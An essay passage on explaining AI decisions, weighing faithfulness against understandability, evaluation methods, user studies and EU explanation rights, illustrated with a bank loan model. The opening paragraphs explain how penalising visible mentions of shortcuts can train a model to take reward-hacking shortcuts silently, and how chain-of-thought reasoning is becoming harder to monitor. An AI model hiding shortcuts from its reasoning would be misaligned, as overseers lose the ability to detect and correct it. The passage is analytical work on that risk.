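A penalty for mentioning shortcuts could teach a model to hide them. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest failure earns none, and mentioning a shortcut loses 4 points. A model that takes the shortcut openly gets 6 points, while one that takes it silently gets 10. Training reinforces the highest-scoring behaviour, so it favours taking the shortcut silently over admitting it or failing honestly. To make honest failure the best option, the developers would have to detect the shortcut in the solution itself.

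In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, words about shortcuts stayed roughly as frequent as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs are not much evidence.

The figure of 61 per cent is easy to misread because it counts words, not shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these figures, a reader of the reasoning could still see most of the shortcuts, but the number left unmentioned had roughly quadrupled.

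There are reasons for concern besides penalties. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models solve harder problems without writing out the steps and can better control what they write. That March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring. By November, Pachocki and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some kinds of training increase this control, and they expect the reasoning of more capable models to become less useful for monitoring.

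### Why neither condition can stand in for the other

Throughout Google's training run, the reasoning presumably remained easy to read, even though its relation to what the model did had changed. The bank therefore can't assume that a clear explanation is faithful, and asking applicants whether they found it clear would not reveal the problem. The circuits have the opposite weakness, because intervening on a group of features can confirm that it produces an answer, but not that anybody outside the field will understand the diagram.

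An explanation can be both easy to understand and close to what the model did. "The model estimated the size of the sum and separately worked out the last digit" is as easy to understand as the model's story about carrying the 1, and much more accurate. Lindsey and colleagues could write that sentence because they had first traced the circuit and then put it into ordinary words, which is what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation. The sentence leaves out nearly all the detail, but a reader can use it to predict, for example, that the model could get the last digit right and the rest of the sum wrong. At present, such sentences take hours of expert work and researchers can produce them for only a minority of short prompts, while a model will produce the story about carrying the 1 without any of that work.

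## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and understood

If explanations are tools, we can test whether they work. We need to test both whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether people understand it. For example, a bank can use its model to check whether a letter explaining a decision is accurate, but it has to find out from applicants whether they understand the letter.

Faithfulness is easy to measure when researchers know the right explanation in advance, which they can ensure by designing the model themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a simulated AI sorts curves into two classes using a known stretch of each curve, and a heatmap marks the stretch it supposedly used. The heatmap's correctness is its overlap with the real stretch, and the researchers set this overlap at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Anyone can likewise check an explanation of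 the loan formula against the formula itself. Nobody knows the right explanation of a real black box in advance, so researchers need indirect tests.

### Deleting inputs and scrambling the model

A deletion test checks whether an explanation's ranking of features is faithful. The researcher removes the highest-ranked feature, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then does the same for the other features. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top features should change the output most.

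Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 4, that debt mattered most. A deletion test can't remove a value outright, so it replaces the value with a typical customer's. If that customer has an income of 50 and a debt of 2, replacing the debt raises the score from 240 to 320, while replacing the income raises it only to 300, so the ranking passes. If the typical customer has an income of 60 and a debt of 3, replacing the debt raises the score to 280 and replacing the income raises it to 360, so the same ranking fails. SHAP's ranking also reversed between these two baselines. A deletion test that uses the same baseline as the explanation method therefore partly checks the method against itself.

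Deletion can also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If a researcher blacks out half a photograph and a network no longer recognises the dog, the missing half may have contained the evidence the network relied on, or the network may be bad at classifying half-black photographs. Retraining the network on such photographs would help rule out the second possibility, but the researcher would then be testing a different network from the one that was explained.

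In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly affected a network's output. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced the maps again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Some methods passed, but the maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps looked much like the output of a program that only traces edges. People also recognise objects by their edges, which may be why such maps seemed convincing. The experiment with randomly labelled digits that Leblanc cites follows the same logic.

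Passing a randomisation check shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. Software that always reversed the true ranking, naming income when debt matters more and debt when income does, would be wrong every time. It would still pass, because its answers would change if someone scrambled the model's formula.

### Honegger's three axioms

Honegger tests explanation methods by comparing their explanations with one another. The tests apply to methods that give each feature a number, such as LIME and SHAP, and consist of three axioms:

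- **Identity:** identical cases must have identical explanations.
- **Separability:** different cases must have different explanations.
- **Stability:** similar cases must have similar explanations.

For numerical predictions such as house prices, Honegger measures stability by comparing two rankings for each house. The first ranks all the other houses by how closely they resemble it, and the second ranks them by how closely their explanations resemble its explanation. The correlation between the two rankings can range from −1 to 1, and the axiom requires it to be above 0.

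Honegger tried this on a model of house prices in the Seattle area, with explanations for 5,355 houses. LIME failed the identity test for every house because it samples randomly, while SHAP passed for every house. Both methods almost always passed the separability test. In about 28.7 million comparisons between different houses, LIME gave identical explanations 134 times and SHAP 28 times. The average correlation for stability was 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP.

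Results were more mixed on a second dataset, about machine failures. For 218,115 predictions by a model made of decision trees, about a tenth of LIME's explanations were duplicates, compared with 312 of SHAP's. But neither method produced any duplicates when Honegger explained 5,456 predictions by a neural network. On the larger set of predictions, SHAP violated stability more often than LIME (316 times against 164), although it did better on each of the four kinds of failure, which were rare in the data.

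Honegger concludes that SHAP's explanations should generally be more accurate than LIME's and easier to understand. The axioms can't establish that they are more accurate, because none of them compares an explanation with the model. Suppose a program copies the figures from an application and presents them as importances, giving income 40 and debt 4. It does well on all three axioms without using the model, because identical applicants get identical explanations, different applicants get different ones, and similar applicants get similar ones.

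Good explanations can also fail these axioms. If LIME gives income a slope of 6.01 in one run and 5.99 in the next for the same applicant, it violates identity as much as if it had given 6 and −6, because the axiom counts any difference. If a bank's model ignores postcodes, two applicants who differ only in postcode ought to get the same explanation, but separability requires different ones. Honegger therefore limits separability to models without irrelevant inputs. However, people often want an explanation of a black box because they don't know which inputs are irrelevant.

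Honegger calls the axioms necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. "Necessary" seems too strong, but large violations are a useful warning. For example, if an applicant asks the same question twice and hears first that debt mattered most and then that income did, they have good reason to complain.

A simpler problem with the claim that SHAP's explanations are easier to understand is that nobody in these tests read them. Tests without people can show that an explanation is wrong, unstable or insensitive to the model, but not that anyone learned anything from it. The bank's reply about logarithms, for example, would pass any test of faithfulness whether or not anyone understood it.

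### Asking people to predict the model

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, as Rogha (2023) notes in *Explain to Decide*, a review of research on AI-assisted decisions. The levels differ in how close they come to real use:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation has people do the real task. A bank could send explanations to refused applicants and see whether more of them succeed when they reapply.
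- **Human-grounded** evaluation has people do a simplified task. Volunteers could read explanations of invented refusals and answer questions about them.
- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people and measures some property that stands in for understanding. Honegger places the three axioms here.

A common simplified task is simulation, which means predicting what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, then predict the model's output for a changed input.

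The refused applicant could take the counterfactual version of the test after reading one of the bank's three replies: the formula, the ranking of debt above income, or the statement that a debt of 2,500 euros would have been low enough for approval.

| Changed application | What the bank would do | Replies that contain enough to predict this |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 2 | Approve (320 points) | The formula; the suggested change, if the applicant assumes that less debt never hurts |
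| Income 45, debt 3 | Approve (315 points) | The formula |
| Income 65, debt 6 | Refuse (260 points) | The formula |

The ranking is faithful, yet it doesn't help answer any of these questions. But the table shows only what a careful reader could work out. Some applicants would make mistakes with the formula, and only an experiment would show how many.

In forward simulation, an explanation such as "your score was below 300" reveals the answer. *ConSim* (2025) describes a three-phase procedure in which participants learn what the task is, then study examples with the model's predictions and perhaps explanations, and finally predict what the model does with new cases. This avoids the problem as long as the new cases come without explanations. Researchers also need to measure how well people predict without explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations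 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses two phases to test whether people predict better after seeing a model's explanations.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation. A language model might predict most loan decisions from information about lending in its training data, whatever the bank's letter contained. Even if the model did use the letter, its correct predictions would show that the letter contained the necessary information, but not that an applicant would find it.

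### Transparent models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people benefit from a simple model whose workings they can see. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model had either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people saw either the weight it gave to each feature or a black box.

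The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers expected, people who could see the two-feature model were the best at predicting it. They also reported more confidence in it than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On typical apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

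The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would notice the model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who saw the model as a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

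The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight they gave it is 0.5. The average weight people gave the prediction did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the model's own weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. They had estimated every price before seeing the model's prediction, so they may already have noticed the unusual apartments.

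The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people by warning some of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the model's weights corrected it less than people who did not, but the difference was no longer significant among those who got the warning. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

A simple, visible model therefore passed the test that matters most on the means-end view, since people understood it well enough to predict it, but it did not help with two things they might want this understanding for. Predicting a model and correcting it require attention to different things. Participants had to think about the price of a bathroom to predict the model, but to correct it they had to notice that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, which the model did not take into account.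 Similarly, an employee who knows the loan formula by heart could calculate a score without noticing that someone had typed an extra zero into the applicant's income.

When the researchers looked back at the first two experiments, they found that people who saw all eight of the model's weights were worse at predicting its output than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

These participants were laypeople working with linear models of house prices, and results may differ for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to use explanations to identify the more accurate of two models. It found no evidence that the number of features affected their success, although explanations from the simplest method worked best.

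### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations usually accompany a prediction, which may be useful by itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated their effects by combining the results of 27 articles about classification tasks. People with both a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. They did better than people with only the prediction by just 0.09 standard deviations, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, this means an average person with both would do better than about 54 per cent of people with only the prediction, where 50 per cent would mean the explanation had no benefit.

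Even 0.09 may be too high, because the benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero, in studies with a low risk. Feature attributions had a benefit of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences were not significant. Counterfactuals may still be useful to loan applicants, who want to know what to change, because Haag's analysis covers people who classify cases with an AI's help.

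Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think most experiments give people too little chance to learn. They reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and never told participants whether their answers were right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they had both, it did 0.30 better, with a wide uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

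A person can improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI would alone, so the negative figure doesn't mean that explanations harmed anyone's decisions. The evidence about feedback is tentative, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave any, and none of them compared people who got it with people who didn't. Still, people probably need to see some outcomes before they can tell when to believe an explanation. Bank employees rarely get this opportunity, because they may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

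Explanations may help experts even when they don't improve accuracy. The trade publication DHInsights reports a study in which physicians received an AI's diagnosis, sometimes with an explanation written by a language model. The explanations did not significantly improve the physicians' accuracy, but the physicians' confidence became a better indicator of whether they were right. This is useful because a doctor who recognises a doubtful diagnosis can order another test. The benefit may depend on the physicians having enough medical knowledge to judge the explanation critically.

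People may also prefer to judge the evidence themselves. Sun asked participants in an information-seeking task which sources they found useful. They overwhelmingly chose the underlying evidence, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had seen an explanation. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. What people report finding useful may differ from what helped them, but these reports suggest that a bank's letter should include the income and debt figures the bank used, so that the applicant can check them.

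### Feeling informed without being informed

"We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" looks like an explanation but gives the applicant no new information. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after placebo pills, and use them to test whether people's satisfaction with an explanation depends on its content.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants had to choose the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. One group got no explanations, another got placebic ones, and a third got explanations they could act on. The third group did significantly better than the others on objective measures of understanding, yet people rated the placebic and actionable explanations as equally satisfying. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used puzzles, actionable explanations also led to higher scores but did not make people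 significantly more satisfied.

Participants in the puzzle study were not significantly more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none. The results therefore don't establish that the empty explanations fooled people, because the questionnaire may have been too crude to detect differences. In either case, a bank can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether its letters work. Both experiments also measured how well people understood or performed the task, not how well they understood a model.

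A feeling of understanding can do harm if it leads people to follow bad advice. Mittelstadt and colleagues hoped that dialogue would improve explanations, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that people could question about an AI's advice. Interfaces with explanations increased people's trust and sense of understanding, which partly explained why they also relied on the AI too much. People who understood each feature's role better, by an objective measure, seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately. This analysis is correlational, so it doesn't prove that feeling well informed caused the over-reliance. But it gives designers a reason to check what users have learned from a conversation as well as how they feel about it.

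Explanations do not reliably increase trust either. Atf and Lewis (2025) analysed 90 studies to re-examine the belief that more explainable systems automatically gain more trust, and they note that experiments have had mixed results. A bank that measured only trust would also not learn whether its model deserves that trust, which matters more.

### Whether prediction is too thin a test

People can predict a model's output without understanding the model. If a bank's model refuses 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always predicts "refused" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue more generally that answering correctly, feeling confident or finding an explanation clear does not by itself demonstrate understanding. They define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, which helps a person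 reason about it and revise their views.

Researchers can answer much of this objection by asking better questions. They can include equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that always giving the same answer scores no better than chance. They can also choose cases that separate people who have grasped the formula from people who have only an approximation. For example, the linear surrogate of the loan formula wrongly predicts an approval for an income of 65 and a debt of 6, so participants who make the same mistake show that they are using an approximation. Researchers could also repeat the test a week later because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, people who do well immediately may not retain what they learned.

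Someone who keeps giving the right answers about unfamiliar cases, without looking them up, has almost certainly grasped some pattern in the model. A person with a complete list of the bank's decisions could pass every one of these tests without understanding the model, but nobody can memorise such a list when there are millions of possible inputs.

Prediction can also be too strict a test of understanding. An applicant may understand that more debt makes extra income less valuable and still get 65 × 4 wrong. Giving people a calculator, or asking only whether the score would rise or fall, would separate bad arithmetic from a lack of understanding. It would be unreasonable to expect someone to predict the exact wording of a language model's reply, but they might well predict that replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model will change its answer to "Sacramento".

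Zhu and colleagues hold that how much understanding is adequate depends on the person, the subject and the purpose. The apartment experiments support this, since the people best at predicting the model were no better at using it and sometimes worse at correcting it. A bank should therefore test the ability each person needs. It could ask refused applicants which of several changes would get them the loan. It could test employees who are supposed to catch the model's mistakes by planting some mistakes among ordinary cases and counting how many they find.

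## Who needs to understand a decision, and what for

Interpretability may itself be only a means to a further goal, as Buchholz's account allows, because a refused applicant usually wants to do something with what they understand. If so, we can ask whether people could reach that goal without interpretability.

### Krishnan's case against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that they often could. Krishnan questions the assumption, held by most of the field, that machine learning has an important "black box problem".

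Part of the argument is that "interpretability" and similar terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand does not help much if nobody has said what understanding an algorithm involves. A summary of the paper by Pedeferri (2021), also called *Against Interpretability*, adds that it is unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Without an agreed concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few inputs, defines interpretability correctly.

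This objection is weaker against a definition that specifies a person and an ability. For example, "this applicant can tell which changes would have got them the loan" is precise enough to test.

The other part of the argument is harder to answer. People who complain about black boxes are usually worried about something else, such as discrimination or unjustified decisions. Krishnan thinks they treat "one possible solution as the problem itself" when they focus on interpretability, and recommends discussing the underlying aims directly.

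Suppose a regulator suspects that a bank's neural network treats women worse than men. The regulator could run 10,000 applications through the network twice, once marked "woman" and once marked "man", with everything else the same. If 400 decisions change and nearly all the changes favour men, the regulator has found discrimination without learning how the network works.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine. Grote considers a model's opacity a problem only if it may undermine one of two purposes: making sure the model works beyond the cases it was developed on, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. The three strategies Grote examines are explainable AI, building interpretable models from the start, and reliabilism, which bases trust on how reliable a model is.

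Krishnan claims that there are other solutions. Erasmus and colleagues find this compelling, but deny that it is a reason to give up on defining interpretability. They think the confusion between terms makes definitions more necessary. Krishnan may not disagree, having written that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### When testing outcomes is not enough

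Krishnan's advice to start from the aim seems right. But if we follow it, we find that some aims do require an explanation.

Checking whether a model is reliable mostly doesn't require understanding its decisions. A bank, for example, can count how many borrowers repay. But a test can miss a fault in the training data if the test cases share it. A system that sorted internet posts by religion did well on unseen posts from the same source, although it relied on irrelevant words. Posts from another source would probably have exposed the fault too, but LIME's explanations gave the researchers a specific reason to look for it.

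Discrimination is harder to detect if the network can use occupation as a proxy for sex. Changing "woman" to "man" in an application might then leave the decision unchanged. The regulator could compare approval rates instead, and might find that the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. This gap could come from differences in income, which lenders have good reason to consider, or from the network penalising occupations that many women have. The regulator needs to know which inputs produce the gap. Information that shows this is an explanation, even if the regulator gets it by running the network many more times.

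Some legal rules restrict what a decision can be based on, whatever its results. EU data protection law, for example, generally prohibits fully automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. A lender could use medical records to predict repayment very accurately and still break this rule, so measuring the accuracy of its predictions would not show whether it had complied.

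Tests of outcomes also provide little information about a single case. If a clerk entered an applicant's debt incorrectly, knowing that the model is right for 95 per cent of borrowers doesn't help that applicant.

### From understanding to what people want

Markus Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, propose a model that includes these aims. In the model, an explanation method provides information that helps a stakeholder understand something about the system. This understanding helps satisfy a desideratum, their term for something the stakeholder wants. Context can affect the result. For example, a loan officer with two minutes per application may learn less from a page of explanation than an applicant who reads it at home.

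They distinguish two parts of satisfying a desideratum such as fairness. The substantial part is whether the system is fair, and the epistemic part is whether the stakeholder can judge if it is. An explanation contributes directly only to the epistemic part. If an applicant learns that a bank deducts points for living in a certain district, they can judge that the model is unfair, but it will remain unfair until someone changes it.

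The disagreement with Krishnan is therefore about how to find out whether a system is fair. Testing outcomes is an alternative to explanations for this purpose, but neither makes the system fairer unless someone acts on the results.

The model also helps identify why an explanation did not achieve its purpose. Suppose the refused applicant applies again a year later and is refused again. The bank's letter may have been inaccurate, or the applicant may have misread it. Or they may have understood it but been unable to pay off any debt, in which case a better explanation would not have helped. In the experiments with apartment prices, the problem lay between understanding and purpose, because people could predict the simple model's output but were no better at correcting it.

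### Four people ask about the same refusal

Mittelstadt and colleagues list several functions of explanations: complying with the law, checking and improving a system, helping developers and the people who work with a system learn from it, and increasing trust between the system and the people it makes decisions about. They add that system builders want to know whether the system works as intended and complies with equality law, while the subjects of its decisions want to know whether it treats them fairly and what they could do differently next time.

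The table applies this to the refused applicant.

| Who is asking | Question | Suitable explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model work as we intended? | The whole formula, along with its strangest results, such as a score of 0 for someone who earns 500,000 euros and owes 10,000 |
| Loan officer | Should I accept this refusal or look at the case again? | The score of 240, the threshold of 300, the two figures behind the score, and a list of what the model ignores |
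| Regulator | Is the bank treating applicants lawfully? | Every input the model uses, and which of them produce any differences in approval rates between groups |
| Applicant | Is this decision right, and what would have changed it? | The income and debt the bank used, and how much either would have had to change |

The loan officer's needs are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the applicant starts a new job next month that pays 52,000 euros. With that income, the score would be 52 × 6 = 312, enough for approval, but the model uses last year's income. The officer can work out the new score from the formula but has no reason to unless they know which income the model uses. A note about what the model leaves out is therefore more useful to the officer than a detailed account of how it works.

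The regulator's and the applicant's explanations would be of little use to each other. Knowing that income accounts for most of the gap between men and women does not tell one woman why the bank refused her, and the regulator can't detect a pattern from one applicant's letter. Erasmus and colleagues cite a similar view from the philosopher Zednik, who holds that different stakeholders should have different kinds of knowledge about a system and that they get it through explanations.

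The table leaves out trust, which is worth having only if the model deserves it.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know how the bank reached it, but may also want to know whether the bank was right. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between the reasons that led someone to act and the reasons that count in favour of the action.

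Krishnan points out that the way an input activates part of a neural network does not straightforwardly correspond to a justification for the output. Citing these activations to justify the output would be like explaining why you gave an answer by describing the neurons firing in your brain.

The comparison fits less well with explanations that use ordinary terms. "Your income was 40,000 euros and your debt was 4,000" describes what caused the refusal, and income and debt are also the kind of facts that could justify it, though the explanation doesn't show that they do. The bank might deduct 50 points from everyone who lives in a certain district and explain this clearly and truthfully. The applicant would then fully understand a decision that could still be indefensible.

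To justify the threshold of 300, the bank needs evidence about borrowers. Suppose it earns 1,000 euros on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 9,000 on each default. Before it introduced the threshold, 12 in 100 borrowers with scores between 200 and 300 defaulted, compared with 3 in 100 of those with higher scores. The bank therefore lost 20,000 euros on every 100 loans to the first group and made 70,000 on every 100 to the second.

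This is a reasonable commercial justification, and because it doesn't mention how the model calculates scores, a bank with an unintelligible network could give it too. Krishnan is therefore right that one can justify a model without interpreting it. But evidence about a group may not convince an applicant who has never missed a payment, and it doesn't settle whether the bank may use a particular kind of information.

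How much an explanation helps depends on the grounds for contesting the decision:

- **The data are wrong.** A copy of the data is enough for the applicant to notice a mistake, and an explanation shows whether it affected the decision.
- **The bank did not follow its own rule.** The applicant needs a faithful explanation of the rule to compare with the decision. If the bank says that everyone with 300 points gets a loan but refused someone with 320, something has gone wrong.
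- **The rule is bad.** An explanation tells the applicant what to object to, but the bank can't defend the rule by repeating how it works.

It is risky for a bank to offer a justification when an applicant has asked for an explanation. If the bank cites missed payments, which its formula ignores, the applicant could successfully dispute them without changing the decision.

### What counts as meaningful information

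The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It can also apply to a company that only supplies credit scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that, under a 2023 ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

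In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave CK a score indicating very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

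An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK went to court again, an expert recommended that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check this information.

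The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because people could not easily understand either. A company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain.

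The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and understandable. According to the ruling, the right exists so that people can express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they can understand why the decision was made. Langer and colleagues describe the same sequence, in which explanation leads to understanding and understanding serves a further purpose.

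Some of the bank's three replies meet this standard better than others. The ranking, "your debt mattered most", resembles the statement about equal weighting that failed in Austria, because the applicant can't tell from it how the bank arrived at 240. The formula is faithful, and short enough that a court might accept it, but an applicant who can't read formulas would need it put into words.

The suggested change has the most direct support. The Court said that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. But "a debt of 2,500 euros would have been enough" does not mention income, and the explanation must enable people to understand which of their data the company used. It would be safer for the bank to write:

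"We used only your income of 40,000 euros and your debt of 4,000 euros. The more debt you have, the more income we require. With your debt, you would have needed an income of 50,000 euros. With your income, you could have had a debt of up to 2,500 euros."

A bank with a neural network could write a similar letter by running the network with different inputs, so the ruling does not seem to prohibit black boxes. But it makes some explanations risky. A linear surrogate describes a procedure the bank did not apply, so the bank would need to show that the explanation is true of the real model. A language model's account of its decision has the same problem, because the account may leave out what influenced the decision.

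CK's case also shows how hard it is for recipients to check an explanation. CK could tell something was wrong only because the company's account contradicted the refusal. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's law, which generally denied people access in such cases. Unlike most applicants, an authority with access to the model can test whether an explanation is faithful.

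Even a faithful explanation may not satisfy critics of the current law. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. The warning is fair, but it mostly concerns whether a decision is justified. A method that describes only the model can't show that the model is mistaken about the applicant.

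### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here, the bank), must provide them. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, which include AI for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

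Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision with the system's help. A loan officer might see the score of 240, have doubts about the applicant's employer and refuse the loan. The bank would then have to explain that the system supplied a score, that the officer made the decision, and that the decision's main elements were income, debt and the employer.

A counterfactual from the model would not be enough here, and could be false. The applicant would have scored 300 with a debt of 2,500 euros, but the officer might still have refused because of the employer. Nobody can test what the officer would have decided on a different application, so the bank has to ask the officer for their reasons.

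Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers, rather than applicants, clear instructions and enough transparency to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A letter explaining one refusal would not meet this requirement, because the bank, as the deployer, needs to know how the system behaves in general, including how accurate it is and where it fails. The formula would help if the instructions also covered its limits. Approximations and feature attributions could also help, because trained staff can learn when not to rely on them.

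The two articles now have different starting dates. In July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 13 and most other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the annex, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The requirements were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then.

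The amendment does not mention Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exclude a loan model that a bank already uses and leaves unchanged.

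If Article 86 already applies, banks have to explain decisions before their suppliers have to provide the information required by Article 13. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot warn in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank that buys its credit model could use the contract to require the supplier to answer questions about individual refusals or to let the bank run the model with different inputs.

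If it does not yet apply, an applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which may not help if a loan officer made the decision. Other laws, such as those on consumer credit, may fill the gap. If they do not, an applicant could have a right to an explanation when a computer refuses the loan automatically, but not when an officer looks at the same score and refuses it for the same reasons.
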